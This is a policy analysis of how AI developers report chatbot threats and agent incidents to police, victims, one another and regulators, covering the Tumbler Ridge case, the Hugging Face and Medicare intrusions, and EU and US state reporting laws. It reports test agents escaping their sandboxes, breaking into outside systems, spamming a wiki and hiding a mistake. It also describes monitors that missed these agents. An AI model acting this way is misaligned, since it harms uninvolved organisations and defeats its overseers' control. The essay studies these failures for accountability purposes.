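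Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, an advocacy group, argues against wider reporting in Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. He expects companies facing large fines and vague duties to send the police "false positives" out of caution. He thinks the police would then see private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see, and users would stop discussing difficult subjects. His worry about privacy is reasonable, and Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's statement on the bill and constitutional rights, lists protection from unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. But Neilson overstates the bill when he says it makes companies refer conversations to crisis services, possibly including the RCMP. The text only has the chatbot direct the user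 to those services.

An invented example shows how large the problem of mistaken referrals could be. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 100 of them, one in a million, are planning a serious attack. The detection rate is the share of these planners whom the company refers to the police. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless users whom it refers. If *b* is the base rate of planners, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of referrals that concern a real planner is

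*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

All the rates below are assumptions, and none of them is an estimate of OpenAI's performance.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 30% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Planners referred | 30 | 80 |
| Planners missed | 70 | 20 |
| Harmless users referred | About 1,000 | About 100,000 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 2.9% | 0.08% |

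With the low threshold, the developer refers 50 more planners to the police, but also 99,000 more harmless users, or nearly 2,000 for each extra planner. Even with the high threshold, about 97% of referrals are mistaken, because harmless users so heavily outnumber planners. If planners were ten times as common, 77% would still be mistaken.

Human review can improve these numbers considerably. Suppose staff read every conversation flagged under the low threshold, refer nine in ten of the real planners to the police, and dismiss 99 in 100 of the harmless users. The police then receive reports on 72 planners and about 1,000 harmless people, which is far better than the high threshold achieves. At 15 minutes per conversation, the work would take roughly 15 full-time reviewers, which a large company could easily afford. It would intrude more on privacy, since company staff would read the conversations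 of 100,000 harmless people. It is also doubtful that reviewers can judge so accurately from text. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the software flagged the account, but the people who assessed it did not refer it to the police.

The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô reports in *Canada kiện OpenAI vì không báo cáo dấu hiệu vụ thảm sát* that the families' lawyers allege OpenAI did not report this case because doing so would have meant reporting thousands of others. That is only an allegation, though the arithmetic makes a large number of reports plausible.

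Large numbers alone need not prevent reporting. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child abuse material. That is about 21,000 a month, compared with roughly 70 a month to the police in the third quarter. But NCMEC exists to receive such reports, and an abuse image is itself evidence of a crime. A violent conversation is often legal, and reporting one means predicting what its author will do. A specialised body could do much of the sorting for the police, but it could not make those predictions accurate.

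The example also leaves out what the police already know. Suppose a force has files on a small group of people whose earlier behaviour makes an attack much more likely, and one in 1,000 of them is planning one. A flag on someone in that group under the low threshold is right about 44% of the time, compared with 0.08% for users in general. The developer can't calculate this without the police files, and the police can't calculate it without the conversation.

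A warning from OpenAI might have made a difference in Tumbler Ridge. According to CP24, the authorities had dealt with the attacker several times and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. Information that looked weak to OpenAI in San Francisco could have looked much stronger to them. They might also have added it to her file and done nothing more, since their earlier contacts with her had not prevented the attack. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, rightly warns against assuming that one report would have stopped it.

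For these reasons, a threshold somewhat lower than OpenAI's old one seems justified, provided that trained people review each case and the company sends the police only what they need to assess it. The evidence doesn't show how much lower it should be. To find out, OpenAI would have to learn what the police discovered after each referral. Bill C-34 would require operators to count their notifications, but not to find out what resulted from each one.

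### What a border adds

A developer in California that decides to warn police in another country has to work out where the user is and which force is responsible. An account may contain little more than an email address and an approximate location. In Canada, for example, the RCMP polices many small towns, while large cities usually have their own forces. A national point of contact, like those rescue services have, would help.

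A company that may refer only imminent threats has hours or days to find the right police officer. With a lower threshold, it would often learn of a danger earlier and have more time to make contact. A high threshold therefore works best when the company has arranged its contacts in advance, which OpenAI apparently hadn't done in Canada.

The law on disclosing user data differs between countries. In the US, the Stored Communications Act limits when providers may hand over the content of messages. It allows disclosure in emergencies that threaten life, but only to government bodies, which the Act defines as American ones. A company that wants to send a conversation directly to Canada's RCMP may need another legal ground, such as the user's consent to its terms, or may have to go through a US agency. It is unsettled how far the Act applies to chatbots. The receiving country may also have its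 own rules about what its police can do with a private conversation that no judge has authorised them to read.

Police can also ask the developer for data in an emergency. OpenAI reports that it received 10 emergency requests from governments in the second half of 2025 and 28 in the first half of 2026. It disclosed data in response to one of the 10, and its figures don't show why the others failed. But police can only ask about an account if they have some reason to think it exists. The Canadian officers who knew the attacker had no obvious reason to write to OpenAI about her, so the first message had to come from the company.

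Foreign authorities can struggle to get information even after an attack. OpenAI shared account information with the RCMP but refused to give British Columbia's government the chat history, according to Sharma in Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner also asked for information about the company's policies and its interactions with the attacker. OpenAI did not comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the documents. By the end of October, OpenAI was challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Companies have legitimate reasons to resist broad demands for user data, but eight months after the attack, Canadian officials outside the police still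 could not check OpenAI's account of its decision against the conversations.

Some governments treat angry talk about officials as terrorism, and a referral to their police could put a harmless user in prison. A developer that lowers its threshold for warning police in Canada therefore has good reason not to apply the same threshold everywhere. It needs to judge the receiving police force as well as the user, and few safety reviewers are trained to do that.

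### After a ban

OpenAI said in an April post that it tells no one but the user about most bans for violence. A ban stops the user from getting further help through that account, but the company also can no longer see what the user is planning there. The families' lawyers allege that OpenAI sends banned users instructions for regaining access after 30 days, according to An ninh Thủ đô. Whether or not that is true, the attacker kept using ChatGPT through another account.

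From June 2025 until the attack, OpenAI's staff were no longer watching the person whose conversations they had seen on the first account. The Canadian authorities had dealt with that person but hadn't seen the conversations. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes Altman's later apology to the town, in which he wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

A developer can also alert someone close to the user instead of the police. Since July 2026 OpenAI has notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account for violating its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny. In April it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact who can receive alerts when they may need support. A relative can act without creating a police record, and the company doesn't have to find the right police force in a foreign country. But a relative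 may ignore the alert or be in danger too, and a user who expects trouble can leave the accounts unlinked.

The measures OpenAI announced in October may add to the number of people it has shut out without telling anyone. ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after this happens several times. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI did not say how many accounts it has banned or paused, so outsiders can't work out how many people it has considered dangerous enough to ban but not to report.

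## How do developers warn each other and the organisations their systems affect?

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's reviewers had to predict what a user might do. When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers, the harm has already begun, and the developer usually has the evidence in its own logs. The developer still has to find that evidence, identify the organisation and decide whom to tell. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to do this in the summer of 2026.

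### How OpenAI and Hugging Face compared notes

OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion on its own but apparently didn't know whose agents were responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company blamed an autonomous AI agent system and promised to contact any affected parties directly.

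On 17 July, staff at OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack on it had affected OpenAI's data, according to a later OpenAI technical report. Apparently neither company knew at the time that OpenAI had caused the attack.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, which at first seemed unrelated. The next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that it had found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

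Hugging Face learned the source of the attack nine days after it began, but only about a day after OpenAI's alert. Hugging Face's public statement may not have made much difference, since the credentials alone would have led OpenAI to call.

In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet when it wasn't allowed to. On 27 June responders looked into suspicious activity by agents and advised that the test could continue. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

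OpenAI warned a software supplier much more quickly. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over a server running software made by JFrog, and OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog the next day. OpenAI already had a written procedure for such reports, its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws it finds in other firms' products, including products it uses itself. The supplier is the obvious company to tell, and it expects such reports.

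OpenAI was less used to telling outside organisations that its agent had been inside their computers. In the technical report, published on 26 August, it was still promising to clarify who decides about notifying affected parties "where appropriate". It did not write to Services Australia about the Medicare breach until two weeks later. OpenAI's plan for internal alerts was far more exact. Its monitors should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing, and if staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they should pause the work.

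Outsiders can check little of this sequence. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, studied the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). All contact between the two companies came later. The dates come largely from OpenAI's account, though Hugging Face took part in the same conversations and could contradict it.

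The agents had also used four accounts at four other services. OpenAI (2026) said in a 28 July update to its announcement that it would keep notifying the owners of such services directly. But the accounts belonged to the services' users, so each service may have to make a second handoff by warning the user whose password the agents used.

### Developer, contractor and victim

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the search on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

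Anthropic took three days, two of them a weekend, to go from discovery to warning, which compares well with the 29 days OpenAI took in the Medicare case. The comparison probably favours Anthropic a little, because it had only three incidents to sort out, from 141,006 test runs, and OpenAI's search was far larger.

Anthropic also uses "notified" loosely. It wrote that it had notified all three organisations on 27 July, but also that it had reached only two and was still trying to contact the third. The two it reached had not detected anything. Anthropic had at most tried to notify the third, which had not acknowledged any notification by the time Anthropic published.

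Some victims may never be warned. In one of the incidents, a model put a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 systems ran it. Anthropic identified the owner of one, a security company, and told the registry's team. It did not mention contacting the owners of the other 14, and it may have had no way to find them.

All three incidents happened in tests that involved Irregular, a security firm that builds and runs such tests for developers. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew about it until Anthropic's search in July.

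When a contractor helps a developer test a model, the developer has the transcripts, which record what the model did and often why. The contractor knows how the test machines were set up and may have network logs showing which outside addresses the model contacted. An organisation whose server the model contacted has only its own logs, and no reason to connect unusual activity in them with a test it has never heard of.

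The contract between the developer and the contractor can settle who reads the logs and who warns whom, but an outside organisation usually can't enforce it and won't know it exists. Each company can also assume that the other is watching. Anthropic wrote that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

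The developer is generally better placed than the contractor to warn the victim, because it can explain what the model did and stop it from doing more. Anthropic took on the task of warning and wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This is a good attitude after an incident, but it doesn't establish whether the developer or the contractor should warn the victim next time.

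A contractor can warn its other clients, which the developer cannot do. Irregular, for example, has also tested models for OpenAI. If a contractor's test machines are mistakenly online for one client, they may be online for others, and only the contractor knows who those clients are. Confidentiality may prevent it from describing what happened, but it could, without naming anyone, ask the others to check their network settings.

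A developer should tell its contractor at once, before it has worked out which outside organisations were affected. Anthropic stopped its own cybersecurity tests on Thursday 23 July but says it notified Irregular the following Monday. Irregular may have heard informally before then, since Anthropic says the two companies did the review together.

Other developers have also reported incidents late. The Indian Express article *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, along with Anthropic, as companies that reported similar incidents months after they happened.

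### OpenAI's disclosure framework

Until September 2026, what OpenAI disclosed depended heavily on how it had classified the event. In the spring, its agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki. OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face incident under its security incident procedures, but it treated the wiki incident as another example of misalignment (behaviour its developers had not intended), according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

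Reuters revealed in early September that OpenAI officials knew about the wiki and chose not to disclose it. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports the company's explanation that the posts didn't amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had reported before. That is a reasonable way to sort research findings, but it is less reasonable for the wiki's owner, who has thousands of unwanted posts to deal with however OpenAI classifies them. NDTV adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties had reported them publicly.

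On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with reports on six earlier cases, the oldest from October 2025. Any employee can now flag a case. Investigators then assess what happened, what remains unknown, whether the case affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, an employee can ask for publication but technical staff decide. A published report describes the event, any harm and how OpenAI discovered it.

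The timetable has three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* sets out:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, which may include notifying third parties | No fixed time |

A breach like the one at Medicare would presumably go on the slow track. The affected system may still have a flaw that others could exploit, which is a good reason not to publish such a case on a fixed day. But this is no reason to delay a private warning to the system's owner, who needs it to repair the flaw. OpenAI has set a target for telling the public about a model that hid a mistake, but the framework has no target for telling an organisation that an agent got into its computers. OpenAI could add one without changing the rest of the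 framework.

The framework binds only OpenAI, which can change it at will. OpenAI says no industry-wide framework with explicit standards exists, and hopes its own will be a first step towards one. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

### The notices to more than 100 organisations

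On 25 September, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of the organisations that its agents had affected. On 30 September, it said it had notified more than 100 by 26 September, according to Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026).

OpenAI sends a notice when a model has bypassed security controls without authorisation or made someone's service less available. If it is unsure whether some data was meant to be public, it sends the notice anyway. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that the company also sends notices about misaligned behaviour that harmed a website or service in other ways, including "agent spam", such as agents using public wiki pages as message boards. The owner of the German wiki would probably qualify for a notice under these criteria, although a few weeks earlier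 OpenAI had not considered the case worth disclosing.

These criteria are broad, so a notice can mean very little. OpenAI stresses that receiving one does not mean that a model saw private information or compromised a system. As with Medicare, only the recipient can determine whether either happened, using its own logs, so sending too many notices still seems better than sending too few.

Many recipients are governments, universities and public agencies, partly because agents doing research tend to look for authoritative sources. According to American newspapers cited by MeriTalk, they include the US departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI generally withholds recipients' names where this protects them, though they can go public themselves. Withholding names makes it easier for an organisation to cooperate quietly, but others with the same weakness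 may not hear of it.

OpenAI expects to spend months searching records for intrusions, and the number of notices still to come depends on what it finds, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. The company estimates that a person would need about 66 million years to read the records, so AI systems narrow them down in three rounds before researchers look at the results. If those systems wrongly dismiss an intrusion, the victim gets no notice.

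Notices became faster in at least one case. On 29 September OpenAI found that its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website in June. It told the state government and the Australian Signals Directorate after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian. Australia's prime minister had already complained publicly about the Medicare delay, so OpenAI may have been unusually careful with Australian cases.

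| Case | Who noticed first | Developer's discovery to warning | Event to warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | About 1 day | 7 to 9 days |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Anthropic | 3 days, with one organisation not yet reached | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | At least 29 days | 83 days |
| New South Wales website | OpenAI | About 2 days | At least 3 months |

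Except in the Medicare case, the developers sent their warnings within days of finding the incident. Most of the delay came before anyone found it. Hugging Face heard soonest after the incident, and it is the only one of these organisations known to have detected the intruder itself.

### What developers tell each other

As far as its account shows, Anthropic learned what to search for from OpenAI's public announcement. The large developers also have a private channel. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, when its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

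The agreement covers three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses, such as a trick that gets round the safeguards of several companies' models. Threats include attempts by outsiders to misuse or tamper with models. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could lead to serious harm. An agent that leaves its test environment and attacks a stranger seems to fit at least the last category.

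Going by the Forum's public description, the agreement makes it easier to share such information, but each company decides what to do with what it receives. A company can therefore be notified without accepting any duty. The agreement also connects only its members. Hugging Face, Irregular and Services Australia were not among the six, so a warning could have circulated among the developers without reaching those three organisations.

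A private warning from OpenAI in late May, when its team saw the first disallowed internet access, could have helped Anthropic a good deal. Anthropic's earliest incident had already happened by then, and its staff later found all three incidents within two days of starting to look. But even with a sharing agreement, OpenAI would have had to recognise what it was seeing before it could warn anyone. Its report says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of agents communicating with each other.

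Competition law also limits what developers can tell each other, because they are rivals. American and European law restrict agreements between competitors that limit output or fix prices, and exchanging business plans can count as evidence of such an agreement. Technical warnings are fairly safe legally. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said jointly that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. In 2015 Congress explicitly exempted such sharing, in a law set to expire after ten years unless renewed.

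A list of the addresses that a rogue agent contacted fits easily within that tradition, but a description of an unreleased model's capabilities and its developer's timetable for resuming training fits less well. The law also makes it harder for competitors to respond together than to warn each other. If several developers agreed to stop a type of training until they had solved a shared problem, they would be agreeing to hold back their products, and their lawyers would want to examine the agreement closely.

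Secrecy further limits what developers share. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, and competitors would learn something from a full account about how OpenAI trains such models. Victims also need confidentiality. Anthropic planned to release a lightly redacted transcript of the software package case but withheld the others to protect the organisations concerned. Lawyers also make developers more cautious about sharing. Some of OpenAI's outside experts worked in support of its outside counsel, an arrangement American companies often use to keep findings out of later lawsuits.

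### Whom to tell first

The computer industry had a similar problem in 2017, when researchers found that most modern processors had design flaws, later known as Spectre and Meltdown, that let one program read another's data. Project Zero, a security team at Google, told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm that June. It normally publishes after 90 days, but it extended the deadline twice, finally to 9 January 2018, because chipmakers, operating system developers and cloud companies all had to prepare fixes. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and began to guess the reason, so the companies disclosed the flaws on 3 January.

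Google left it to the chipmakers to decide whether to tell governments. Intel told a limited group of customers, which according to the Wall Street Journal included the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, but not the US government. It later explained to Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. The CERT Coordination Center, a US institute that advises the public on such problems, was not told either. It first advised replacing the processor, but soon changed this to installing updates. Smaller cloud companies, including Scaleway and OVH, had to start work on the day of the announcement, and they set up a shared chat channel to exchange what they knew.

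The companies had a serious argument for a short list, because the risk of a leak rises quickly as the list grows. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking the secret (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten recipients and 63% for a hundred. But the people who chose the list knew more about who could repair the flaws than about who would have to advise the public, so they could easily overlook the drawback of leaving those advisers out.

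The argument for waiting is weaker once an agent has used a flaw to break in. Hiding the intrusion from the victim does not protect them from the agent, and they may need to replace passwords that same day. JFrog's situation in July was closer to the chipmakers' because it had to repair software that many other companies used, and publishing the details early could have helped attackers.

After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, a developer has several parties to notify but needn't notify them all at once. It should tell the victim first, with whatever facts are available, and the software supplier on the same day if possible. The warning to other developers can omit the victim's name and the details of the flaw, because those developers mainly need to know what to look for in their own logs.

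## What does the law require developers to report, and to whom?

When a developer's AI agent breaks into an organisation's systems, any warning the developer gives that organisation is usually voluntary. The EU and California already require some developers to report serious AI incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. These reports normally go to a public authority in the jurisdiction that made the law, and none of the laws requires the developer to tell the affected organisation.

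### The two European duties

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One, in Article 73, applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid. They must report "serious incidents", meaning those that directly or indirectly lead to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

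Under Article 73, the provider reports to the market surveillance authority, roughly a product safety regulator, of the member state where the incident occurred. It must do so within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within ten days if someone has died and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or involves a widespread infringement. It may send an incomplete report first. The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days and inform the European Commission immediately. The American laws set no deadline for the recipient of a report.

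The start date changed when the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July. According to an unofficial online guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it postponed the high-risk obligations by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and policing, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Article 73 has little practical effect before those dates, because the postponed rules appear to include the ones that determine which systems are high-risk. A lawyer could still argue that it has applied since August 2026, because it is in a different chapter from most of the postponed obligations.

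The other duty, in Article 55, has applied since August 2025. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most capable models on the EU market, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. According to the guide, the Omnibus did not roll back anything already in force.

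The Act doesn't define "undue delay" in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. The Code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Act's own definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches.

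These duties apply to American developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. The amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) covers such providers wherever they are established.

### Three American states with nearly the same law

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California, New York and Illinois as using the same core template. All three regulate developers of frontier models, which they define as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It requires these developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

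- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), changes them or steals them, and a death or bodily injury results
- harm results when a "catastrophic risk" materialises
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

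A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

Evading control therefore doesn't trigger a reporting duty by itself. In the invented ferry case, the developer could admit that its agent had escaped its control and still not have to report it in California, because nobody was hurt and the agent hadn't deceived the developer.

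New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy the four triggers almost word for word. New York's governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July. The state news service Capitol News Illinois said that developers there must report any incident that could harm the state, a far broader duty than the one in the Act, and gave the damage threshold as $1 million instead of $1 billion. Illinois postpones some duties, including the yearly independent audit, until 2028, but BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, gives 1 January 2027 as the date the law takes effect.

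| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Receiver | Passing the report on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted critical infrastructure, infringed fundamental-rights rules | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | To the Commission immediately; confidential details to other countries only under a confidentiality arrangement |
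| EU, Article 55 and the Code (since August 2025) | The same harms; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same limit on confidential details |
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | The four critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | May go to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies |
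| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same four | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | May go to "other governmental entities" |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | The same four | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | May go to the General Assembly, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies |

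All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In that case, the developer must tell an "appropriate" authority, which may be a police force or a public safety agency with jurisdiction.

New York and Illinois give developers less time to report than California does, and they count that time from an earlier point. In both states, a developer must report within 72 hours of having enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so it can't put off the deadline by continuing to investigate. California counts from "discovering" the incident, and a cautious company could claim that it hasn't discovered an incident until it has confirmed it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI first explained its 29-day delay by saying that it was validating the facts. Under New York's wording, that would have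 been a poor excuse, had the law applied.

The penalties are modest. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about two days' spending on OpenAI's search of its old records. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. All three states require every frontier developer to report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to do so.

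### Would any of these duties have applied to Medicare?

Even if California's law covered the model behind the Medicare breach, OpenAI had no duty to report it. The breach didn't qualify as loss of control because nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. The remaining category, deception, includes only deception against the developer. The agent got past Services Australia's controls, but the public account of the case doesn't describe any deception against OpenAI. New York's and Illinois' laws were not yet in force and would not have required a report either.

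The July attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. The hacking test behind it was not obviously designed to make the agents deceive OpenAI, so the exemption for tests might not apply. OpenAI's agents had also stored files on an outside service. The company would have had to decide whether the agents had deceived its monitoring or the monitoring had missed them, and then whether this materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer makes both judgements before any official sees the case.

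Article 73 would not have covered the Medicare breach either, even if it had been fully in force. An internal research agent is not a high-risk system on the EU market, the breach caused none of the listed harms, and Australia has no market surveillance authority under EU law. The rule most likely to apply is the Code's deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If the Code covered the agent's model and OpenAI classed the breach as serious, the company would have had to report within five days of learning that its model was involved. Counting from the date when its staff had the incident on file, the deadline would have been about 17 August, 24 days before Services Australia received its email. However, the report would have gone to Brussels. OpenAI could also have argued that the breach was not a serious incident because it caused none of the Act's listed harms.

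So none of these duties would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia or anyone else in Australia. They also would not have required it to warn the Canadian police before the Tumbler Ridge attack, because a user's apparent plan to shoot people is not a critical safety incident and no harm had yet happened.

One American rule might require a developer to report a more serious incident to a foreign agency. Suppose an agent escaped its developer's control and disabled a Chilean hospital's systems, leaving one patient dead and others in danger. The 24-hour rule would apply, and the authority "with jurisdiction" over the hospital would most naturally be Chilean. But none of the three statutes specifies whether the authority can be foreign, and a developer could argue from the phrase "as required by law" that a call to the FBI is enough. California's 15-day report to the Office of Emergency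 Services would be due in any case, and its form has no field for the country where the harm occurred.

General data breach laws don't fill this gap. The EU's data protection regulation, for example, gives the organisation responsible for personal data 72 hours to report a breach. That organisation is usually the victim and, like Services Australia, it may not have noticed the intrusion.

Article 26 of the AI Act comes closest to creating a duty between companies. It requires a company that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident to tell the system's provider first. This helps the provider learn about harm it can't see, but the duty only covers companies that chose to use the system. These rules don't mention outsiders whose servers an agent has entered and who have no contract with any of the companies involved.

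### What a regulator may pass on

California lets its Office of Emergency Services and attorney general send developers' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The natural reading is that they may not send them to anyone else. On that reading, a California official who wanted to warn Australia would have to go through the federal government, and nothing obliges the federal government to pass the warning on.

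California also exempts the reports from its public records law. The exemption mainly lets an office refuse a journalist's request, and doesn't by itself forbid a call to a foreign counterpart. The instructions for forwarding reports are more likely to make officials hesitate. Before sending a report to anyone, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list of risks doesn't mention the interests of the organisation whose computers the model entered, although a sympathetic official could treat them as a matter of public safety. Illinois uses almost the same wording and the same closed list of recipients.

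New York gives its officials much more freedom. They may send reports to "other governmental entities" at their discretion, and they may weigh factors such as the severity of the incident, whether the risk continues and whether they need to coordinate with other bodies. They "may" consider trade secrets but don't have to. This wording doesn't exclude foreign governments. A forwarded report stays exempt from New York's public records law, but New York can't control what happens to it in the receiving country. If a New York official had sent a confidential report to the Australian government, for example, the minister might have tabled it in parliament with the Medicare documents.

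Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that they obtain under the Act. They may share it with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. This is sensible as a permanent rule, but officials have to negotiate the arrangement before an incident happens. Without one, they might still send a short warning stripped of confidential details, which may be enough for the owner of a vulnerable server.

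Without such contacts, foreign agencies would learn about American incidents mostly from yearly summaries. The first summaries are due from January 2027 in California, from 2028 in New York and by 2029 in Illinois. The summaries contain only anonymised, aggregated information, so the owner of an affected system would not recognise its own case.

New York and Illinois require each large developer to register a point of contact and two substitutes, who answer inquiries about the law from the state office "or other governmental entities". Illinois will publish the list of registered developers without the contact details, so a foreign agency would have to ask the state for those details. Any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the three state offices, and the statutes don't exclude foreigners. The offices aren't required to review these public reports, though they must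 review reports from developers.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, January 2026) criticized the European Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 for having no comparable reporting route for users, researchers or civil society groups. Such a route would mainly help victims who have noticed the harm and suspect an AI system but can't tell whose it is.

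Legislators understandably wrote the rules this way, because a regulator supervises the companies in its market and needs reports to do so. State lawmakers may also have been reluctant to let a state office deal with foreign governments, since the US Constitution leaves foreign relations largely to the federal government. But requiring developers to notify the owners of servers their agents have entered wouldn't involve a state in diplomacy. The developer already has the information, and OpenAI sent more than 100 such notices though no law required it.

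### Narrow and wide triggers

The narrow triggers help protect a small office, which can fall behind quickly because an official has to read each report. If OpenAI had reported each of those 100 or so cases separately, one official spending three working days on each would have needed well over a year. Many of the cases would have been trivial, because OpenAI's criteria for notices are so broad, and staff who read mostly trivial reports may miss a serious one.

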